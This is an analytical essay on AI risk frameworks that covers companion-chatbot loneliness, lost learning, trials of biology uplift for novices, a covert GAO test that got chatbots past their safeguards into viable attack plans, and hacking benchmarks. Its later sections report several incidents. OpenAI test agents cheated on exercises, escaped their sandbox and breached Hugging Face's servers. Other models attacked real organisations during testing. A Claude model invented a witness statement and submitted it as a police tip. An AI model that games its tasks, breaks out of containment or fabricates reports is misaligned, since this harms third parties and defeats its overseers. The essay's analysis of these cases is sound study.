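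Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that, after adjustment for other factors, companion users had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than others. If a quarter of the others were very lonely, that would correspond to roughly 36% of the companion users. But the researchers couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonely, or whether something else explains both. The sample is also a problem because, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), Gallup surveyed people online without selecting them at random in 14 of the 16 countries.

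An American survey makes it harder to blame AI for most loneliness. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* covers a March 2026 report by the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection, based on 2,383 people aged 13 to 24. Those from low-income households were much less likely to use AI, yet 21% of them felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of those from high-income households. Among those who talked to AI about their feelings, the researchers found one group who used it alongside friends and family and another who used it instead, because they felt they couldn't burden the people around them. An average over both groups could easily hide harm to the second.

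Surveys give very different figures for how common this is. Researchers at Bangor University in Wales found that 96% of 1,009 teenage users had used an AI companion, nearly three times Gallup's share. The Bangor survey counted systems such as ChatGPT and asked only people who were already users, so the two figures aren't comparable. According to The Tab's *Bangor University research reveals 96 per cent of teenagers are using AI* (2026), over two-thirds of those teenagers saw no effect on their friendships, and a quarter thought AI was helping them make more human friends. The researchers supported efforts to prevent extreme cases but warned against moral panic.

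In one extreme case, a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after long, intimate exchanges with bots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better*, Harrison Dupré describes lawsuits that accuse the company and Google of releasing a reckless product that harmed several minors. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that about one in three teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The nonprofit recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions.

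A child's death is serious and irreversible, so "everyday harm" is a poor name for it. Yet a single death falls far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's 2026 governance framework has a lower threshold, which includes the risk of more than 50 deaths from a single incident. Fifty-one people dying separately at home over a year might not count as a single incident.

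### Orphan risks and the end of the persuasion category

Andrew Maynard, who studies how institutions handle the risks of new technology, calls harms that fall through such gaps "orphan risks". Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure them, how severe they are, whether anyone can audit them, and how much dealing with them would disadvantage the company against competitors. He developed the paper from a draft by Fable 5, a tool made by Anthropic, one of the companies the paper examines.

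A decline in pupils' ability to build an argument would probably meet none of the four criteria. It takes years to measure and causes no deaths. An auditor would have to test pupils, since the model's files contain no evidence of it. A company that made its chatbot refuse to write book reports would lose pupils to a competitor that didn't.

Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI made it one of four risk categories it tracked, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy, each rated from low to critical. Sixteen months later the company removed persuasion, saying it was a poor fit for its definition of severe harm. OpenAI thought society had to solve some of the problems, and for those it pointed to its work on industry standards and state laws for showing where online content comes from.

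OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the persuasion category: rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These are real measures, but OpenAI had given up a published scale that let outsiders see how persuasive it judged each model to be and at what point it had promised to act. Maynard's complaint that the new measures are discretionary seems fair.

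Persuasion partly returned in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown. OpenAI wrote the document in response to new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

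OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It defines three levels of ability each for hacking and weapons but none for manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, since persuasive messages look much alike and an influence campaign may be visible only across thousands of accounts. OpenAI could still set a threshold for how much manipulation it would have to find before restricting a model, but its framework doesn't include one.

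### Why a halt wouldn't help with homework

People who prefer a short list of catastrophic capabilities can acknowledge all of these harms. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many risks below the framework's threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. If every harm from a chatbot could trigger the same response as help with a pathogen, companies would constantly halt their work or, more likely, stop taking the response seriously.

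The remedies are different too. A school can supervise its exams, and parents can sue a company whose product harms their child. This is roughly why Kevin Frazier would leave "boring AI" to existing law. Schools and parents can act after the harm appears, but by then it would be too late to undo an engineered epidemic.

Halting development, the most drastic response in the companies' frameworks, would also do very little for the pupil with the *Frankenstein* report. GPT-4 was already capable enough to harm learning in 2023. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between newer and older versions of ChatGPT. This suggests that how students use a chatbot matters more than how capable it is, though it doesn't prove that the versions had equal effects.

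This is a convincing case against using capability thresholds for schoolwork, but a weaker reason to worry less, because it depends on people noticing the harm and being able to repair it.

### Making up for lost practice

In the ALEKS data, results improved at home while supervised results got worse, so a school that relied on homework marks would have concluded that its pupils were doing better. The software could make the same mistake and mark a topic as mastered when the student had only pasted in an answer. Schools need supervised work to see the problem, and Rismanchian and colleagues worry that the cost of supervision would fall hardest on poorly funded institutions. They suggest setting more problems that are hard to hand to AI, but admit that agents able to operate a browser will keep reducing the number of such problems.

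Repair depends on practice. Suppose someone forgets a fifth of a skill every year:

skill next year = 0.8 × skill this year + practice

In an invented example, a skill stays at 100 if practice adds 20 points a year. If practice falls by 30%, close to the fall in time that high-school students spent on word problems, the skill drops to about 80 after five years and continues falling towards 70. Restoring full practice after those five years brings it back to about 93 in another five. The loss in this example can be reversed, but only slowly, and only if the person resumes full practice.

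*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a cycle in which students who hand over their thinking get worse at it, and so need the chatbot more. The study found that careful use of AI didn't automatically come with academic seniority or experience with the tools, which counts against the hope that students will grow out of the habit. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) is more optimistic. In its mathematical model, people build up a debt of work they couldn't reproduce or check without AI, and reduce it through deliberate unaided practice. But the model assumes that this practice works, and nobody has shown how well it works for a 17-year-old who has avoided writing essays since the age of 12.

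People have made similar complaints about calculators. Rismanchian and colleagues respond by distinguishing between offloading a small task and surrendering the reasoning. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, and a pupil with a spelling checker still has to work out why Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature. A chatbot can supply both the spelling and the reason. A pupil who has already worked out the reason loses much less by asking a chatbot for help with the prose.

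Under OpenAI's fifth test, a slow harm counts only if no feasible measure can stop it. Lost skill probably fails that test, because schools have measures that would help. But the test doesn't cover whether schools will use them in time, which matters because pupils are in school for only so many years. Adults can learn to write a good essay at 30, but few will have a teacher who makes them do it. None of the learning experiments measured how much lost skill pupils could recover in a year of unaided work after relying on chatbots for years.

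## Whether expert answers let novices do harm

A chatbot can give a pupil a finished book report, but it can give someone who wants to make a virus at most instructions. That person still has to find the materials, do the laboratory work and notice when it goes wrong. People who base serious safety concern on specific capabilities worry that expert answers bring such a person much closer to succeeding. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the remaining physical work.

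Researchers have studied this disagreement most closely in biology. In some tests they question a model, in others they have people write plans with a model's help, and in a few they have people do laboratory work, which is as close as anyone can responsibly get to the harm itself.

### Better than experts on paper

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with people who have PhDs or similar experience. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38%. Models overtook them in early 2024, and the best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. The gap is wider for troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and what to do about it. On biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. The institute used AI models to mark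 the troubleshooting answers and is still working out how to check their marks, so the exact scores are less certain than the models' lead.

METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so the earlier result isn't explained by some experts answering questions outside their own subjects.

People using a model can miss much of the help it could give them. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and novices with a model's help scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have had older models, which would explain some of the difference, but they probably also failed to get or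 recognise many of the right answers a model could have given them.

Scores like these have influenced companies' decisions to add safeguards. But an expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which facts matter, which a beginner with a failed experiment has to do alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that ordinary lab work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from charts in published papers may miss.

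Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real projects up to the moment when the laboratory made a decision, and asked them to make it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria across 20 tasks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a beginner generally couldn't. But the criteria depend on what the laboratory did, so an agent may have lost marks for a different choice that would have worked as well.

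### What 4.7 times the odds means

Written plans are a step closer to harm, because a person has to get something useful out of the model. An early study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, found little effect. It tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, some of whom got GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the model gave more help to the people who already knew more.

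The UK AI Security Institute later found a much larger effect. It asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.8 to 7.9.

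Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 4.7 to 9, which is a chance of 4.7 / 13.7, or about 34%. If *p* is the share of people who succeed with the internet alone, the share who succeed with the model is

4.7*p* / (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*)

| Succeed with the internet alone | Succeed with the model | How many times as likely |
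|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The institute doesn't give the internet group's success rate alongside the ratio, so a reader can't tell which row applies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the ratio as "almost five times more likely", which is nearly right if 1% of the internet group succeeded but badly wrong if half did. The success rate also matters for judging the danger, because after a rise from 1% to 4.5%, nearly everyone would still have a plan that can't work.

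"Feasible" also has a limited meaning here. The institute marks protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It checked its marking by testing selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory. That is good evidence that the marks are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the novices could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

In other evaluations, Hindustan Times reports, PhD-level biologists using Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models wrote better protocols for complex virology, and wrote them much faster, than biologists with only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the real experiment fail. When the biologists proposed something unworkable, the model often encouraged them and elaborated on the idea. In a separate test, biology experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, and one evaluator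 said it had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, compares novices who used the newer Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing rival, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small, covered one pathogen and found no statistically significant result. Because both groups used a model, the trial can help show whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk, but not how much either model helps novices compared with using the internet alone.

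### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest published trial of what novices can actually do. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

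Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modeled the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a statement of each goal, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The AI companies' safety filters were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. But the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, and this would have made it hard to pick a more flattering measure later.

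| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, those who kept attending | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, one fewer person succeeded with the models than without them. But the models seemed to help people grow cells, since those with the models did so about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in the models' favour if they had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The six-day difference meets that standard (P = 0.02), but among the success rates in the table, only the comparison of people who kept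 attending does. That comparison is somewhat weaker evidence, because dropping out can upset the balance created by random assignment, and because making many comparisons raises the chance that one will pass by luck.

Hong and colleagues devised the analysis behind the 1.42 estimate afterwards, because so few people had finished. The estimate suggests modest help but is compatible with no help. The five-step calculation showed how small gains at each step can multiply, but in the same analysis the estimated ratio across the three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The probability that this ratio was above 1, meaning that the models helped, was about 78%.

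Participants with models also got further through the procedures. In 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than participants without models. Even so, they thought the models less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a piece of equipment, which is difficult to learn from text.

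People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It published no figures for those studies, and it is unclear whether using the model more led to the success, because someone whose experiment is going well has more to ask about.

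### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The models may still have helped. The interval for the core tasks runs up to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, but also with their cutting it by three-quarters.

The trial is evidence against an effect as large as the one on written plans. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would mean about 25% succeed with one. That is nearly four times as many, which is outside the interval. The lower end of the UK institute's range, 2.8 times the odds, would mean about 16%, which is inside it. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, but some of the advantage in written plans probably didn't carry over to laboratory work.

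Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the core tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* appropriately concludes only that the result gives some confidence there was no large effect.

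Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected more, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat showed a fivefold improvement, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than performance, since most people who could make a virus would never try, and some of those who tried would fail at a later stage or get caught. But the same people had just overestimated the models, so their judgements are a weak basis for a risk threshold.

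### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The novices may have failed because the models gave them bad advice, in which case better models would help. But if they failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that people learn by doing, better text might not help them much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main problem.

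But many of those 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the earlier figure. The people who chose well may have been more capable in other ways, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, this is convincing evidence that bad advice held some of them back. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

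The age of the models therefore matters. Participants started with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, although getting correct advice from a computer is only part of the work.

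Manual skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and 39 sessions of practice.

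### What alarmed the biologists

Some experts qualified to judge a chatbot's answers find them frightening. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, tested a chatbot for an AI company and found that it volunteered additional steps in a hypothetical attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes him telling the New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added safeguards after the test, but Relman considered them insufficient.

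Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect publicly available information and don't enable harm in the real world, although they acknowledged continuing risks. The public availability of the information is less reassuring than it sounds, because finding and connecting scattered facts can still take an expert, and a model can do some of that work. Whether the answers enable harm depends on what people can accomplish with them, which neither the companies nor Relman can determine by reading the answers.

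Relman's experience weakens one argument for calm, that beginners often don't know what to ask. A model that volunteers the next step makes that less of a handicap. But a beginner also needs to know when the next step is wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied cold war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Relman could tell, so an answer that frightens an expert isn't necessarily one a novice could use.

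People with some training may therefore be the greater concern. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that someone with an advanced biology degree might gain more than a complete novice. The OpenAI study from the GPT-4 era weakly supports this. Someone planning an attack also has good reason to avoid asking colleagues for the advice that an honest professional could get from them.

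### A covert test with bombs and power lines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ordinary chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies and published the results on 18 November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators used two platforms to plan a bomb attack on a crowd and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. The test didn't involve biology. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused some requests or resisted in other ways, but each supplied usable information within 12 hours.

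The GAO judged the plans largely viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts the GAO consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect. Nobody carried out the plans, and they contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

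Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, concluded that the threat is no longer theoretical. The test is good evidence that safeguards on the main American chatbots could fail against a persistent user. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbots helped the investigators plan attacks better than a search engine would have, because no group of investigators planned the same attacks with a search engine. Anthropic raised this objection, and the GAO accepted that such a test would have value but replied that it had not set out to find how much time the chatbots saved, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so it is hard to say how far a less experienced person would have got.

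The companies also argued in their defence that the models have changed. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses using GPT-6 Astra and found that it generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. This was a test of the safeguards, and a newer model that refuses more may still be better at planning an attack for someone who gets past them.

The laboratory trial offers little reassurance about conventional attacks. They require less delicate physical work than making a virus, so a written plan may lose less of its value when someone tries to carry it out. But people planned such attacks long before chatbots existed, which makes the missing comparison with a search engine even more important.

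### A trial that could settle more

A better biology trial would use current models and enough people to detect a modest effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with a model, a standard formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. They could use fewer people if they gave them more time and that raised the success rate in both groups.

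The trial should include people with basic biological training as well as complete novices, because OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower weapons threshold both concern people with some relevant or technical background. Participants should also have to set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. A third group could use the models of mid-2025, which would show how much of any improvement came from better models and how much from people being more used to chatbots.

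It would be hard to keep treating laboratory work as a strong barrier if novices with current models finished several times as often as those without. If the trial ruled out even a doubling of the completion rate, high troubleshooting scores would seem a poor reason for special restrictions on that generation of models.

Even this trial would have to use a harmless virus. Making parts of a real weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft researchers designed altered sequences on a computer but didn't make any to test whether they worked, after a warning that this might look like weapons development. No published study has tested whether AI helps people make dangerous pathogens, or keep up production long enough to make a weapon.

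The other difficulty is that new models come out faster than trial results. Active Site took six months to publish its results, and four frontier models with better biological abilities came out in that time. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, and Reflection has begun early work on laboratory trials. There seems to be no published laboratory trial yet of novices using 2026 models.

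## What changes when a model acts instead of writing

The novices in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in a stocked laboratory, and very few of them finished the core tasks. By contrast, hacking is entirely digital, so an agent can complete the whole task by producing the right commands.

It is also easy to check whether an attack worked. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the testers hide a short piece of text inside a system, and the model passes if it returns that text. A program can check this instantly, so developers can let a model try thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed. This makes hacking easy to train as well as to test.

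Companies have restricted help with biology mostly as a precaution. In computer security, models have already carried out whole attacks, including some on real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of each of its hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate the model's 80% *time horizon*, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed four times out of five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

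If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that models' time horizons have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's November 2025 estimate was 8 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about an hour and a half at the newer one.

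AISI also gives a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which shows only how far the estimate moves when the institute leaves out any one model. This is not a confidence interval. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or the shortage of long tasks, so the real uncertainty is wider. Still, other estimates are fairly close. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software engineering tests. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

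By then, the test no longer had enough hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI had deliberately set a low limit on how much text a model could process. Both models beat the 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

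In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later evaluation with harder tests, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no route planted for the attacker to find.

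The institute published the results on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of them. A typical GPT-6.2 run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. All 23 successes were on the same small network, which had no real users or cloud services, so they are better evidence of consistency than of how the models would do against a real company.

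Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. Both points seem right. The test does show that models can do more than follow steps someone has set out for them.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

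In July 2026 OpenAI was running a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each one, an agent had to find a security flaw and show that it could be used. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had turned off the usual safety filters to measure their full ability. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents running on the research model did most of what followed.

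OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents looking for the answers instead of solving the exercises. They left one another messages in a shared software service, and from 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test data, seemed a likely place to find solutions. The agents found login details that its users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July they worked their way into its live systems. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

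This is much like a pupil breaking into the exam board's office to steal the mark scheme. Some of the exercises may have been impossible to solve. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's staff to check their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials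 among the agents' files.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the security holes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

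This is OpenAI's account of its own failure, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the key findings. In late July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the victim's 23 pages with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI's later report is much fuller and includes the ignored warning, which makes it easier to believe.

### Dangerous ability or a badly sealed test

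One reading is that the intrusion demonstrated a dangerous ability. The agents found unknown flaws, combined them with stolen credentials and went from one foothold to control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, without human direction. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress drew this conclusion when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example. The bill's draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have inspired it.

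The other reading is that OpenAI failed at ordinary containment. Many separate test runs shared one set of credentials for the service, and staff let a run continue after an alert. Dubach emphasises that the models acted as part of an agent system, and that its tools, permissions, network paths and time shaped what they could do. OpenAI's follow-up experiments support that view. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by more than 99%.

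Anthropic's findings that month support the containment reading more strongly. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains, so a model could have mistaken a real company's website for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in these cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out.

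The agents were able to get past barriers that would have stopped earlier models, and nobody stopped them for days because containment was poor. OpenAI points to training as the reason they went looking for a way out. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI's reviews found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training that produced the research model. AISI says in a summary of its work that it has found cheating in all of its hacking tests too. The automatic check that makes it easy to train models to hack can also reward a model for getting the flag by cheating.

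Better behaviour per agent is only partly reassuring when a company runs a lot of agents. More than 1,000 took part in the Hugging Face incident, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

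The independence assumption is generous as well, because in July one agent's discovery went on the message board for the rest to use.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, five days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, a much less capable model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which took almost no skill. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of them was the site's tip form. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene.

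A spam filter caught the message, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

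Anthropic published the case on 9 October with others, including one in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The company describes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). That doesn't fit the police tip very well, since there was no rule against forms for Claude to work around. The tip is closer to an invented quotation in a book report, except that the model could send it to the police.

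### What a capability threshold would have caught

Permission was involved in July, along with capability and propensity. Permission can mean what the system lets an agent do or what the people in charge have agreed to, and the two often differ.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finding unknown flaws and combining them over several days | Filling in a web form |
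| Propensity | Looking for the answers when an exercise seemed impossible | Inventing a witness statement and sending it |
| What the system allowed | No direct internet access, until the agents got round the controls | Open access to the web |
| What people had agreed to | Attacks on the exercises only | Example tasks, with nothing said about forms |

A capability threshold would not have prevented the tip. A threshold low enough to apply to Haiku 4.5 would apply to every model that can fill in a form, including one that submits a pupil's homework. A rule against submitting forms would have been simpler.

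The Hugging Face case is closer. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for hacking (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The research model had no such designation in July, so OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards during development of Critical models didn't apply. OpenAI never planned to release the model, so its pre-release safeguards didn't apply either. A lower threshold that covered internal models might have led OpenAI to build a stronger sandbox.

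ExploitGym was one of the tests OpenAI used to find out how capable its models were. A developer that waits for the score before tightening security will run the test under its old security, so it needs to decide on security beforehand, using a forecast from earlier models.

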